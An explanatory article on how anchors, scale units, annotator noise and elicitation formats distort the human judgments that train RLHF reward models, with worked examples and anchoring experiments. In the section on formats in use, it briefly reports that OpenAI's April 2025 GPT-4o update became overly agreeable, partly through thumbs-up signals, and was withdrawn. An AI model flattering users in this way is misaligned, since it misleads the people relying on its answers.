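# How anchors and units distort the human value judgments used to train AI models

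## How human judgments become a reward, and where anchors and units enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mostly for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or medical advice strikes the right tone. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. The developer pays annotators to judge the outputs and fits a reward model to their judgments. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that get high numbers.

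Annotators' values reach the model only through their answers to questions. Each question has an elicitation format, such as a score or a choice, along with anchors and a unit. An anchor is anything a judgment is pulled toward or made against, and a unit is what one step of the answer stands for. Changing an anchor or unit can change an annotator's answer even when their values stay the same, and the reward model cannot distinguish this from a change in values.

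### Four ways to judge two answers

Suppose a man writes that he has taken ibuprofen every day for two weeks and his stomach now hurts, and he asks whether he can keep taking it. Answer A tells him to stop and call a doctor, and lists the signs of bleeding that need emergency care. Answer B explains that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach and suggests taking it with food. An annotator who thinks A is better could report that preference in several formats.

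- As pointwise ratings, which score each answer by itself: on a scale from 1 to 7, A gets 6 and B gets 4.
- As a pairwise comparison: she picks A.
- As ratios to a reference item, here a third answer that the developer has declared to be worth 1: A is worth 1.5 and B 0.75.
- As willingness to pay, the most she would give up in money to have the answer: $12 for A and $4 for B.

These reports differ in how much arithmetic they support. The usual terms for this come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, and *S. S. Stevens Revisited* explains his classification with everyday examples. The numbers on an ordinal scale give only an order, as with the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, equal gaps stand for equal differences, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as with length.

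The choice between A and B is only ordinal. The ratios and the dollar amounts have the form of a ratio scale, though an annotator who writes "1.5" may not have a ratio in mind. Developers routinely average the 1-7 scores, which assumes that the steps between scores are equal. Suppose three annotators give A scores of 5, 5 and 5, and give B scores of 3, 4 and 7. The mean favors A, by 5 to 4.67. But if these annotators reserve the top of the scale for something exceptional, their 7 might correspond to a 10 on a scale with equal steps. B's mean would then be 5.67, and B would win. The medians, 5 for A and 4 for B, would not change.

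### Fitting the reward model

Fitting a reward model means adjusting its parameters until a loss, a measure of its errors on the annotators' data, is as small as possible. Write r(A) for the number that the reward model gives to answer A. With scores, the basic loss is squared error:

(r(A) − 6)² + (r(B) − 4)²

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one family of reward models this way for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. They used five-point ratings coded from 0 to 4. These models are trained to predict the annotators' numbers, so if every annotator scored one point higher, the models would learn to do so too.

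A choice supplies no number to copy, so the developer needs a formula that connects choices to scores. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives step by step. Each answer has a positive strength p, and the chance that an annotator picks A over B is A's share of the total, p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). A neural network more naturally produces numbers that can also be negative, so one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r). Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then gives:

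P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73 and a gap of 2 about 0.88. The loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability of the annotator's choice. If r(A) exceeds r(B) by 1, the loss is 0.31 if she picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. Training minimizes the total loss over thousands of pairs, which widens the gap where annotators agree and narrows it where they split. The formula uses only differences between scores, and *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation".

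Many annotation forms also ask how much better the preferred answer is, and a developer who wants to use that information has to turn words into numbers. Wang and colleagues coded "slightly better" as 1, "better" as 2 and "much better" as 3, and tried two ways of putting this number, m, into the loss. One, which Meta introduced with its Llama 2 models, subtracts m from the gap between the two answers' scores, so that a "much better" pair needs a wider gap to reach the same loss. The other multiplies the whole loss by m, so that a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Both methods treat "much better" as three times "slightly better", a ratio that the developer chose and no annotator gave. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the subtracted term for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank at scale.

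### Filtering and training against the reward

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-n, which samples n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. If four answers to the ibuprofen question get rewards of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. This doesn't change the language model. In rejection sampling, the developer also collects the highest-reward outputs across many prompts and trains the model to imitate them. Lambert says developers usually sample 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt.

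The developer can pick the best answer to each prompt, or pool all the answers and take those with the highest rewards. In Lambert's worked example of five prompts with four answers each, the pooled method keeps two answers to one prompt and none to another. Pooling therefore needs rewards that are comparable across prompts. Training with squared error on scores is at least meant to produce such rewards, unlike training with the Bradley-Terry loss.

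Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model continually. The model writes answers, the reward model or a mixture of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated answers more likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes for ChatGPT. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting too far from a reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Some papers on training algorithms call this copy an "anchor", but it differs from an anchor in a judgment because annotators don't judge anything against it.

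All these methods search for answers with high rewards, so they can amplify a small error in the reward. If the elicitation format gave a slight edge to confident answers, a larger n would yield more of them. Lambert's *Lecture 8* makes the general point that heavy optimization amplifies biases from the data in the model's behavior.

### Formats in use in 2025 and 2026

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairwise choices, reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps ratings as supplementary data. The evidence for this is limited. Lambert describes data collection as one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline, and as of 2026 he knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data along with the collection methods. The balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is also unknown.

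NVIDIA has published more than most developers about how it turns human judgments into a reward. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. The annotators answered on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero and a separate option for "neither response is valid". This dataset helped train the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). That reward model is a language model that reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and adds a comparison score from 1 to 6. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps this mix of individual and comparison scores.

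Rubrics have become the main alternative to choices. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria written for one prompt, each covering a distinct aspect of quality. For the ibuprofen question, a rubric might award two points for naming the signs of bleeding. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call rubrics and preferences the two dominant forms of supervision where answers cannot be checked automatically. Consumer products add a cruder format, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down click. OpenAI used these clicks from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal for an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable, and thought the clicks had probably contributed.

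None of these pipelines asks annotators for ratios or for amounts of money.

### Where an anchor or a unit can enter

The most obvious distortion comes from an arbitrary anchor, a number that shifts a judgment even though it carries no information about the answer. For example, the annotation page might show "Case 85" above the ibuprofen question, or a survey might ask whether the annotator would pay $50 before asking for the most she would pay.

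A reference item, by contrast, is included on purpose, and ratings can depend on it to some extent without harm. If the developer swaps the reference answer for one half as good, the annotator should double both her ratios, from 1.5 to 3 for A and from 0.75 to 1.5 for B, so that A is still worth twice B. The swap distorts her judgments if it changes how A compares with B, for instance because the weak reference makes both answers look excellent and she gives each a 3.

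The other items in a batch can also act as anchors, even if no one chose them as a standard. Answer B may earn a 5 after ten dangerous answers and a 3 after ten careful ones. In a pairwise comparison, the batch is just two answers. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. The reinforcement learning stage of *Nemotron 3 Nano* also scores answers by comparison. It arranges 16 answers to a prompt in a circle, and the reward model compares each with only its two neighbors. An answer's base reward is the average of its scores from those two comparisons, so any influence a neighbor has on a score directly affects the reward.

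The ends and labels of the scale also affect the score. An annotator may give A a 6 if 7 means "very good" and a 5 if it means "could not be improved". Comparison scales have ends and labels too. Lambert shows a five-point version with a tie in the middle and an eight-point version, from Anthropic's early work, that makes the annotator favor one response. Wang and colleagues left the tie out of HelpSteer2-Preference so that annotators had to choose. Because annotators disagreed, 22% of the pairs still averaged to zero, and the team dropped them from training.

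The unit of the answer can also distort judgments, most visibly when the unit is money. The $8 difference between A and B matters more to some annotators than to others, and "$12" might mean the value of this answer or of a month of such answers. Scale points can cause a similar problem when a developer adds up points from different scales. *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses a comparison score to break ties between answers with the same helpfulness score. The first answer gains 3.5 minus the comparison score, and the second loses the same amount. Say A and B both get 4 for helpfulness, and the comparison score is 2, where 1 means that A is far superior. A moves to 5.5 and B to 2.5, a gap of three points. If the reward model had scored them 5 and 4 for helpfulness, the gap would have been one point whatever the comparison score, so two answers that tie on helpfulness can end up further apart than two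 that don't.

### Procedure invariance, noise and shared shifts

Using any one of these formats without checking it against another assumes procedure invariance, which Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, define as the requirement that strategically equivalent methods of elicitation yield the same preference order. Only the order has to match, so the scores 6 and 4 are consistent with $12 and $4 because both put A ahead. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concluded that equivalent methods often produce systematically different answers, and asked in what sense preferences exist if their order depends on the method. In training, the same annotators could steer a model in one direction through their scores and in another through their choices.

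Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that reward modeling treats errors in judgment as random noise that cancels in aggregation, while the artifacts of elicitation are systematic. A little algebra shows why it matters. Write an annotator's score for an answer as

score = v + b + e

where v is the value the developer wants to measure, b is a shift that all annotators share because they all saw the same page, and e is an error that differs from one annotator to the next and is zero on average. If e typically has a size of 1.5 points, the average of three independent annotators is still off by about 0.87 for that reason alone, and the average of a hundred by only 0.15. A shift of half a point is half a point in both averages.

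If the shift b is the same for A and B, it cancels when their scores are compared, and best-of-n on this prompt picks the same winner as before. The shift does harm when it differs between answers, either because annotators saw A and B next to different numbers or references, or because the format favors a feature that A has and B lacks. It also does harm when the developer pools scores across prompts that annotators judged under different conditions.

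The usual quality checks are poor at finding such a shift because they look for disagreement. For each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments, then dropped pairs where even those three were far apart or averaged to zero. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. This filtering is a sensible defense against careless annotators, but it can't detect a shift that all annotators share, and the outlier it removes might come from an annotator who resisted the anchor. Yang and colleagues point out that, more generally, agreement can be high because annotators have converged on surface cues.

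HelpSteer3-Preference may contain an example. Judgments cluster near −2 and +2 in the general, science and coding parts of the data, but around 0 in the multilingual part. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three parts, and another vendor, Translated, supplied those for the multilingual part. The dataset's developers suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger verdicts, but they note that the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between answers. Easier prompts may not explain the gap, because Scale AI's annotators gave strong verdicts on the coding prompts, which came from the same collection of prompts volunteered by ChatGPT users. But the vendor may not explain it either, because Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, where judgments cluster around 0. No part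 of HelpSteer3-Preference went to both vendors, so the data can't settle the question. If the vendor is the cause, adding annotators from the same vendor would not help, and one would have to send the same prompts to both.

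## Theory: what comparisons and ratings can reveal about value

Even with unlimited honest annotators whose answers no anchor shifts, comparisons would not show how much better one answer is than another, or whether either is any good. Ratings appear to show both, but they do so only if annotators mean the same thing by the same number. Otherwise, the missing information has to come from something other than the annotators' values, usually an assumption in the formula or a habit of the annotators.

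### Noise as the unit of comparisons

Choices carry information about the size of a difference only because annotators are inconsistent. If they always picked the better answer, A would win every time, whether it was slightly or vastly better. With some noise, close pairs split the annotators and distant pairs don't. Write v for an answer's value, and suppose that an annotator picks the answer whose value plus a random error is higher. For a suitable distribution of errors with scale s,

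P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(v(A) − v(B))/s))

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which s equals 1, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) demonstrates. The developer never observes s, so the reward model ends up with

r(A) − r(B) = (v(A) − v(B))/s

which is the difference in value measured in units of noise.

Suppose annotators pick A over B 88% of the time. The fitted gap in value is the logarithm of the odds, about 2. If the same annotators work late and their noise doubles, they pick A only 73% of the time and the gap shrinks to 1, though they value the two answers as before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calculates that doubling the noise reduces label accuracy from 90% to 75%. A confusing annotation page could also add noise, which would look like a weaker preference in the data.

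Noise can also vary from prompt to prompt, for instance because some tasks are unclear. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that multiplying a prompt's values and its noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged, so collecting more choices cannot separate the two. Disagreement has the same effect as noise. If 88% of annotators are certain they prefer A and 12% are certain they prefer B, the fitted gap is again 2. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe this as disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model can express only by shrinking the gap.

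Large differences that annotators rarely notice are the worrying case for safety. For example, two answers about ibuprofen may read equally well while one gives a dangerous dose. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard because the answers are close from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. Annotators split almost evenly on both kinds, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both a small gap. When the signal is weak, Xing's lower bound on the number of labels needed just to tell which answer is better grows with the square of the noise, so twice the noise requires about four times as many labels.

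### Uneven noise can reverse an order

Noise that is the same everywhere only rescales the rewards. Xing gives an example in which uneven noise changes the order. Three answers to one prompt have values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Perhaps B and C share a layout that makes the difference between them easy to spot, while A looks unlike either. With one setting of the example's noise, the choices come out like this:

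| Pair | True gap | How often annotators pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair and fits a Bradley-Terry model, B scores about 1.11, A about 0.98 and C zero, which puts A and B in the wrong order. When every pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank items by their total share of wins, and B wins 64% of its comparisons while A wins 60%. Collecting more data would not correct the order.

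Under the Bradley-Terry model, log odds must add up, so if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, A should beat C about 92% of the time. Departures from this rule are one symptom of the problem, and Xing looked for them in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare language models. They made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, against 2.5% expected from sampling error alone (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins. The votes also pool many people and prompts, which can produce departures without any difference in attention.

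Another experiment that Xing analyzed shows more directly that people differ in noise. In it, 25 participants made 31,854 judgments of which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true gaps, and how steeply choices responded to them varied sixfold between participants. The task tested eyesight and attention, so that figure may not apply to judging text. Participants also took 2.2 seconds on average over ties and 1.4 seconds over the largest gaps, so response times contained information about the size of a gap that single choices lacked. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to train reward models, but compares times only within the same annotator, since people read at different speeds, and only among texts of similar length. It also compares "slight" and "clear" preferences only within the same annotator, because people may use those words differently.

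### The free zero and the penalty for drift

Since comparisons fix only the differences between answers to the same prompt, the zero is free for each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show why this does no harm in the standard form of reinforcement learning. The penalty for drifting from the reference policy is usually a multiple β of the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y from the trained model, where π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes y and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference policy. Training maximizes

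average reward − β × KL divergence

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing. That requires r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same number for every answer to a prompt, which rearranges to

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A constant k added to every reward multiplies both exp(r(y)/β) and Z by exp(k/β), and the two cancel. Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimization (DPO) on this result. DPO skips the separate reward model, takes β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward, and fits the language model to the comparisons directly. The unknown Z is the same for both answers in a pair, so it drops out.

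The unit does not cancel, because multiplying the reward by c is equivalent to dividing β by c, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Suppose the reference policy writes only A and B, equally often, and β is 0.5. A reward gap of 2 in A's favor gives odds of exp(4), or about 55 to 1, so the trained model writes A 98% of the time. With the tired annotators' gap of 1, the odds are exp(2), and the model writes A 88% of the time.

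A developer could compensate for uniformly noisier annotators by halving β. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, which would make much of this correction automatically. But one β can't correct for noise that differs between prompts. Training would then change the model more where answers are easy to judge than where they are hard to judge, even if the differences in value were equal. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their spread would remove this imbalance, but also real differences in how much the choice of answer matters. The spread also affects the speed of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when the initial model's answers receive similar rewards, the training signal nearly vanishes and the model barely changes for a long time.

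Neither problem affects best-of-n on a single prompt, because only the order of the rewards matters there. They can affect the selection of top answers from a pool of prompts. The section on valuation in money covers a proof that orderings alone cannot determine trade-offs across prompts.

### Ratings from annotators who use the scale differently

A rating scale has fixed ends, which seem to supply the missing zero and unit. The trouble is that annotators use different parts of it. Suppose there are ten answers to the ibuprofen question, five that tell the man to see a doctor and five that only suggest taking the pills with food. On a scale from 1 to 7, a lenient annotator gives the doctor answers 6 and the food answers 5. A strict annotator gives them 3 and 2. Both prefer the doctor answers, but each rates only half of the batch:

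| | Doctor answers | Food answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator's scores | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 |
| Lenient annotator's scores | 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Average raw score | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Average standardized score | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The raw averages favor the food answers, against the opinion of both annotators. This could not happen if both had rated all ten answers, so the simplest protection is to give everyone the same items or to assign items evenly.

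The usual fix is to standardize each annotator's scores by subtracting her mean and dividing by her standard deviation. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) describes this as a way to stop harsh raters from dominating the result. The strict annotator's mean is 2.8 and her standard deviation is 0.4, so her 3 becomes 0.5 and her 2 becomes −2. The lenient annotator's 6 becomes 2 and her 5 becomes −0.5, which puts the averages in the right order.

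Standardized scores also have a defect. A doctor answer gets 0.5 from the strict annotator and 2 from the other, although both rated it one point above a food answer, because the strict annotator happened to see mostly doctor answers. As *ELQA* (2022) explains, a standardized score shows only whether an answer did better or worse than the others that annotator saw. If one annotator had rated only doctor answers and the other only food answers, each set would average zero and the preference for doctor answers would disappear. Standardizing therefore compares each answer with the rest of its batch, even if the annotator ignored the batch when rating. It also gives every annotator's scores the same spread, whether the original scores varied widely out of habit or because the answers really differed more.

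Other corrections relax some of these assumptions. *ReasonEdit* (2026), on evaluating image edits, rejects standardizing 1-5 ratings because they take few values and don't follow a bell curve. It instead converts each score to a percentile of that annotator's scores, which keeps her order but still depends on which edits she saw. The choice of correction can affect results. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), raw and standardized averages ranked the translation systems differently.

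Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates how each annotator converts reward into a score:

score = slope × reward + offset + error

The reward comes from a shared reward model, so an annotator who saw better answers does not automatically look lenient. A person's slope and offset are unreliable when estimated from few ratings, so Raj pulls them toward the population average. If the variance of slopes between people and the variance of the estimate of one person's slope are both 4, the estimate moves halfway to the average. Raj tested this on 0-100 scores from 1,394 people in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models. The typical error in predicting a new score was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each person and 23.3 with the partial correction. Accuracy at predicting which answer a person preferred stayed at 68%, because a line with a positive slope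 never changes the order of the answers.

Given such difficulties, many researchers would keep only each annotator's ranking. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, report that the program chair of a machine learning conference in 2012 found normalizing reviewers' scores "significantly harmful". But they prove that keeping only the rankings discards usable information, even if each annotator distorts the scale in an arbitrary way that preserves order. Suppose one doctor answer and one food answer are assigned at random, one to the strict annotator and one to the lenient annotator. Each annotator sees only one answer, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right 50% of the time. Wang and Shah instead pick the higher-scoring answer with a probability that rises with the gap d between the scores, for example (1 + d/(1 + d))/2. If the strict annotator gets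 the doctor answer, it scores 3 and the food answer scores 5, and the rule is right 17% of the time. If the lenient annotator gets the doctor answer, it scores 6 and the food answer scores 2, and the rule is right 90% of the time. On average, the rule is right 53% of the time.

The gain in this example is tiny, and it depends on random assignment. Wang and Shah also warn that in quick crowd work, people's scores may not agree with their rankings, and rankings are often easier to give. Their theorem supports retaining the scores that careful annotators give more strongly than it supports asking hurried annotators for scores.

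### Fixing the zero and the unit

One could try to learn the noise along with the value. Fang and colleagues study a reward model that gives each answer a mean r and a standard deviation s, with normally distributed impressions around the mean. The chance of choosing A is then

Φ((r(A) − r(B))/√(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Adding a constant to every mean leaves this chance unchanged, and so does doubling all the means and standard deviations together. The more flexible model therefore can't find its own unit. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem only by fixing the noise in advance.

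Fang and colleagues repair the model with two extra labels per answer, which record whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Put "acceptable" at 0 and "excellent" at 1. Suppose 84% of judgments call an answer acceptable and 50% call it excellent. In a normal distribution, 84% means that the average impression lies one standard deviation above the low bar, and 50% means that it lies exactly on the high bar. So r is 1 and s is 1. If only 69% had called it acceptable, the average would lie half a standard deviation above the low bar and still on the high one, which makes r 1 and s 2. In general, with bars at τ1 and τ2 and the corresponding numbers of standard deviations z1 and z2,

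s = (τ2 − τ1)/(z1 − z2) and r = τ1 + s × z1

The two bars are anchors in the sense of standards to judge against, and the reward is only as stable as they are. If a batch of excellent answers makes annotators stricter about "acceptable", the reward's zero shifts for that batch. Because two labels are used to estimate two unknowns, no data remain to check the assumption of a normal distribution for a single answer. In their experiments on real preference data, Fang and colleagues took scores from other reward models or from model judges and cut them at fixed percentiles, instead of asking people about the bars. The zero and unit therefore came from those models.

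Khorasani and colleagues consider another source of units, the numerical margins that developers assign to "slightly better" or "better". They prove that known margins can determine a prompt's noise scale, provided that the margins can't all be written as differences between scores for individual answers. If A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 2, such scores exist and the scale remains undetermined. If all three margins are 1, no scores fit, and this inconsistency determines the scale. The theorem assumes more information than annotators supply. It also requires several comparisons per prompt, while most prompts in the paper's data have only one distinct pair of answers.

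A shift that all annotators share is harder to remove than an unknown unit. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) gives each annotator a bias toward some attribute of an answer, such as length, and adds it to the reward when she judges an answer with that attribute. Suppose length is worth nothing and three annotators have biases of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 toward long answers. If length is instead worth 1 and their biases are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, every annotator chooses with the same probabilities as before. As long as shared comparisons link the annotators, we can estimate from them that the third annotator's bias exceeds the first's by 1, but we can estimate the biases only up to a common offset. This offset is the shared shift b of the previous section, and no analysis of the same comparisons can remove it. It also wouldn't necessarily produce the mismatches that Xing looked for, because a uniform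 taste for an attribute fits a Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

The developer has to choose the offset, which affects the trained model. Moving an amount c from the biases into the reward multiplies the odds of an answer with the attribute, relative to the same answer without it, by exp(c/β). With c at 1 and β at 0.5, that is a factor of 7.4. The developer can keep the attribute as common as it was under the reference policy or set a target, such as half of all answers. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice a normative decision that the labels do not determine.

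### Graded labels and ties

Graded labels show the strength of a preference more directly than repeated choices. A developer can estimate from the labels how large a gap "slightly better" represents, rather than choosing a number in advance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an annotator forms a noisy impression of the gap between two answers and reports the band in which it falls. Suppose a tie covers impressions from −0.5 to 0.5, "A is slightly better" covers 0.5 to 1.5, and stronger verdicts for A lie above that. If the true gap is 1 and the noise is logistic with a scale of 1, annotators favor B 18% of the time, report a tie 20% of the time, call A slightly better 24% of the time and give a stronger verdict for A 38% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards and the band boundaries together until the predicted percentages match the labels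 as closely as possible. Ties then count as evidence that a gap is small, so developers need not discard them.

The boundaries are also in units of noise, and they can grow without limit during training. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the rewards put every training pair in the right band, multiplying the rewards and boundaries by any number above 1 lowers the loss. They add a penalty on large boundaries to prevent this growth, so the weight of the penalty helps set the unit. They also prove that if annotators apply the labels the same way whichever answer comes first, the boundaries for A and B must mirror each other. Imposing this symmetry usually improved results in their tests.

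Learned boundaries offer some protection against annotators who use labels too strongly or too weakly. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted between a quarter and all of the labels by one level, the average score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. But a single set of boundaries can't correct for a habit that only some annotators have. If Scale AI's annotators gave stronger verdicts in HelpSteer3-Preference because of their training, a model that used the same boundaries for all annotators would still turn those verdicts into larger gaps.

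Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer this answer, and that a tie means 50%. These percentages become targets in the Bradley-Terry loss, where 75% corresponds to a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.1. Their one assumption is that the labels average out to the true share of the population. If that share is 80%, three-level labels satisfy the assumption when 60% of annotators say "better" and 40% say "same", since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Liu and colleagues prove that graded labels lead to the same solution as binary ones with unlimited data, and leave less room for overfitting with limited data. The benefit depends on annotators judging other people's preferences without bias, and an anchor on the page could easily bias them. The percentages in the instructions could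 also become anchors.

### Keeping only the order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency, so developers don't need exact reward values. They accept any transformation of the true reward that preserves this order, which makes the Bradley-Terry model one option among several. As an alternative, they split each pair, label the preferred answer 1 and the other 0, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a prompt and a single answer. They use the classifier's output as the reward.

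This is sound for best-of-n, but not for training with a KL penalty. If three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the reference policy writes each equally often, and β is 1, then the trained model writes them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Raising the middle reward to 1.9 keeps the order the same but changes the shares to 7%, 44% and 49%. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that two reward models can agree on every ranking and still produce different policies.

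Dropping the Bradley-Terry formula does not guarantee the right order either. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are more often right when the true gap is larger. Xing's example breaks that assumption, because annotators spot B's lead of 1 over C far more often than A's lead of 2. A classifier trained on those comparisons would estimate B's win rate at 64% and A's at 60%, so it too would rank B first.

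## Laboratory experiments with arbitrary numbers

Anchors shift real annotators' answers, although theories may assume for convenience that they don't. Psychologists have measured how far a number can shift people's estimates since 1974, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100. They asked people whether African countries' percentage share of United Nations membership was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the share. The wheel appeared to stop at random, so people had no reason to think its number was related to the UN. According to LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's later book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, people who saw a 10 estimated 25% on average, and people who saw a 65 estimated 45%.

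### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, devised a way to compare the size of this pull across questions. A calibration group first estimates each quantity without any anchor. The experimenters take the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors, and two more groups compare the quantity with one of the anchors before estimating it. The anchoring index is

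index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor)/(high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index is 0 if people ignore the anchors and 1 if their median estimates are as far apart as the anchors. For the length of the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles and the median estimates were 300 and 1,500, so the index is 1,200/1,930, or 0.62. The median in the calibration group, which saw no anchor, was 800 miles. The low anchor therefore moved the median 500 of the 730 miles from 800 down to 70, and the high anchor moved it 700 of the 1,200 miles from 800 up to 2,000.

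An annotation form could produce the same effect by showing a suggested score. Suppose annotators rate an answer from 0 to 100, and their median rating is 52 when the form suggests 20 and 64 when it suggests 80. The index is only 0.2, but if answer A were shown with the suggested 20 and answer B with the suggested 80, B would gain 12 points relative to A. That would reverse any preference for A of less than 12 points.

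### Three explanations

The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor and, if it is implausible, moves away from it until she reaches a plausible value. An annotator who would accept any score from 4 to 6 for an answer stops at 6 when the form shows a 7 and at 4 when it shows a 1. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed selective recall instead. Someone who considers whether an answer deserves a 7 looks for its strengths, and someone who considers a 1 looks for its faults, so they form different opinions of the same answer.

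Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed that the anchor distorts the response scale. A person who has just estimated a raccoon's weight at 20 pounds may feel that 1,000 pounds is enormous, and so give a lower number for a giraffe even though their idea of the giraffe's size hasn't changed. In their experiments, seeing a number changed how people used that scale but did not affect related judgments on similar scales.

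| Explanation | What the anchor changes | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Where the search for a number starts | More time and effort, or a format with no number to start from |
| Selective recall | The annotator's opinion of the answer | Removing the anchor; a new format comes too late |
| Scale distortion | What the points on the scale mean to her | Switching to another scale or to a choice |

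Scale distortion matters most for training data because it leaves the annotator's opinion of the answer intact, so a developer could recover that opinion by asking for a pairwise comparison. Selective recall changes the opinion itself, so a pairwise comparison would reflect the altered opinion.

There is evidence against each explanation. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if people adjust step by step from an anchor, they should stay closer to it when time is short. They ran four preregistered experiments with a total of 898 people. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after hints that the true length lay above or below some number. A time limit cut the median duration of the task from 266 to 124 seconds. The gap between estimates after high and low hints was 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without it,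 a difference well within chance. Another experiment, with 368 people and questions such as the height of the tallest redwood, also showed strong anchoring and no effect of time. Röseler and colleagues acknowledge that people may have adjusted faster under pressure instead of stopping earlier, but the results give developers little reason to expect that slower work would eliminate anchoring. As for selective recall, they believe earlier experiments had already falsified it.

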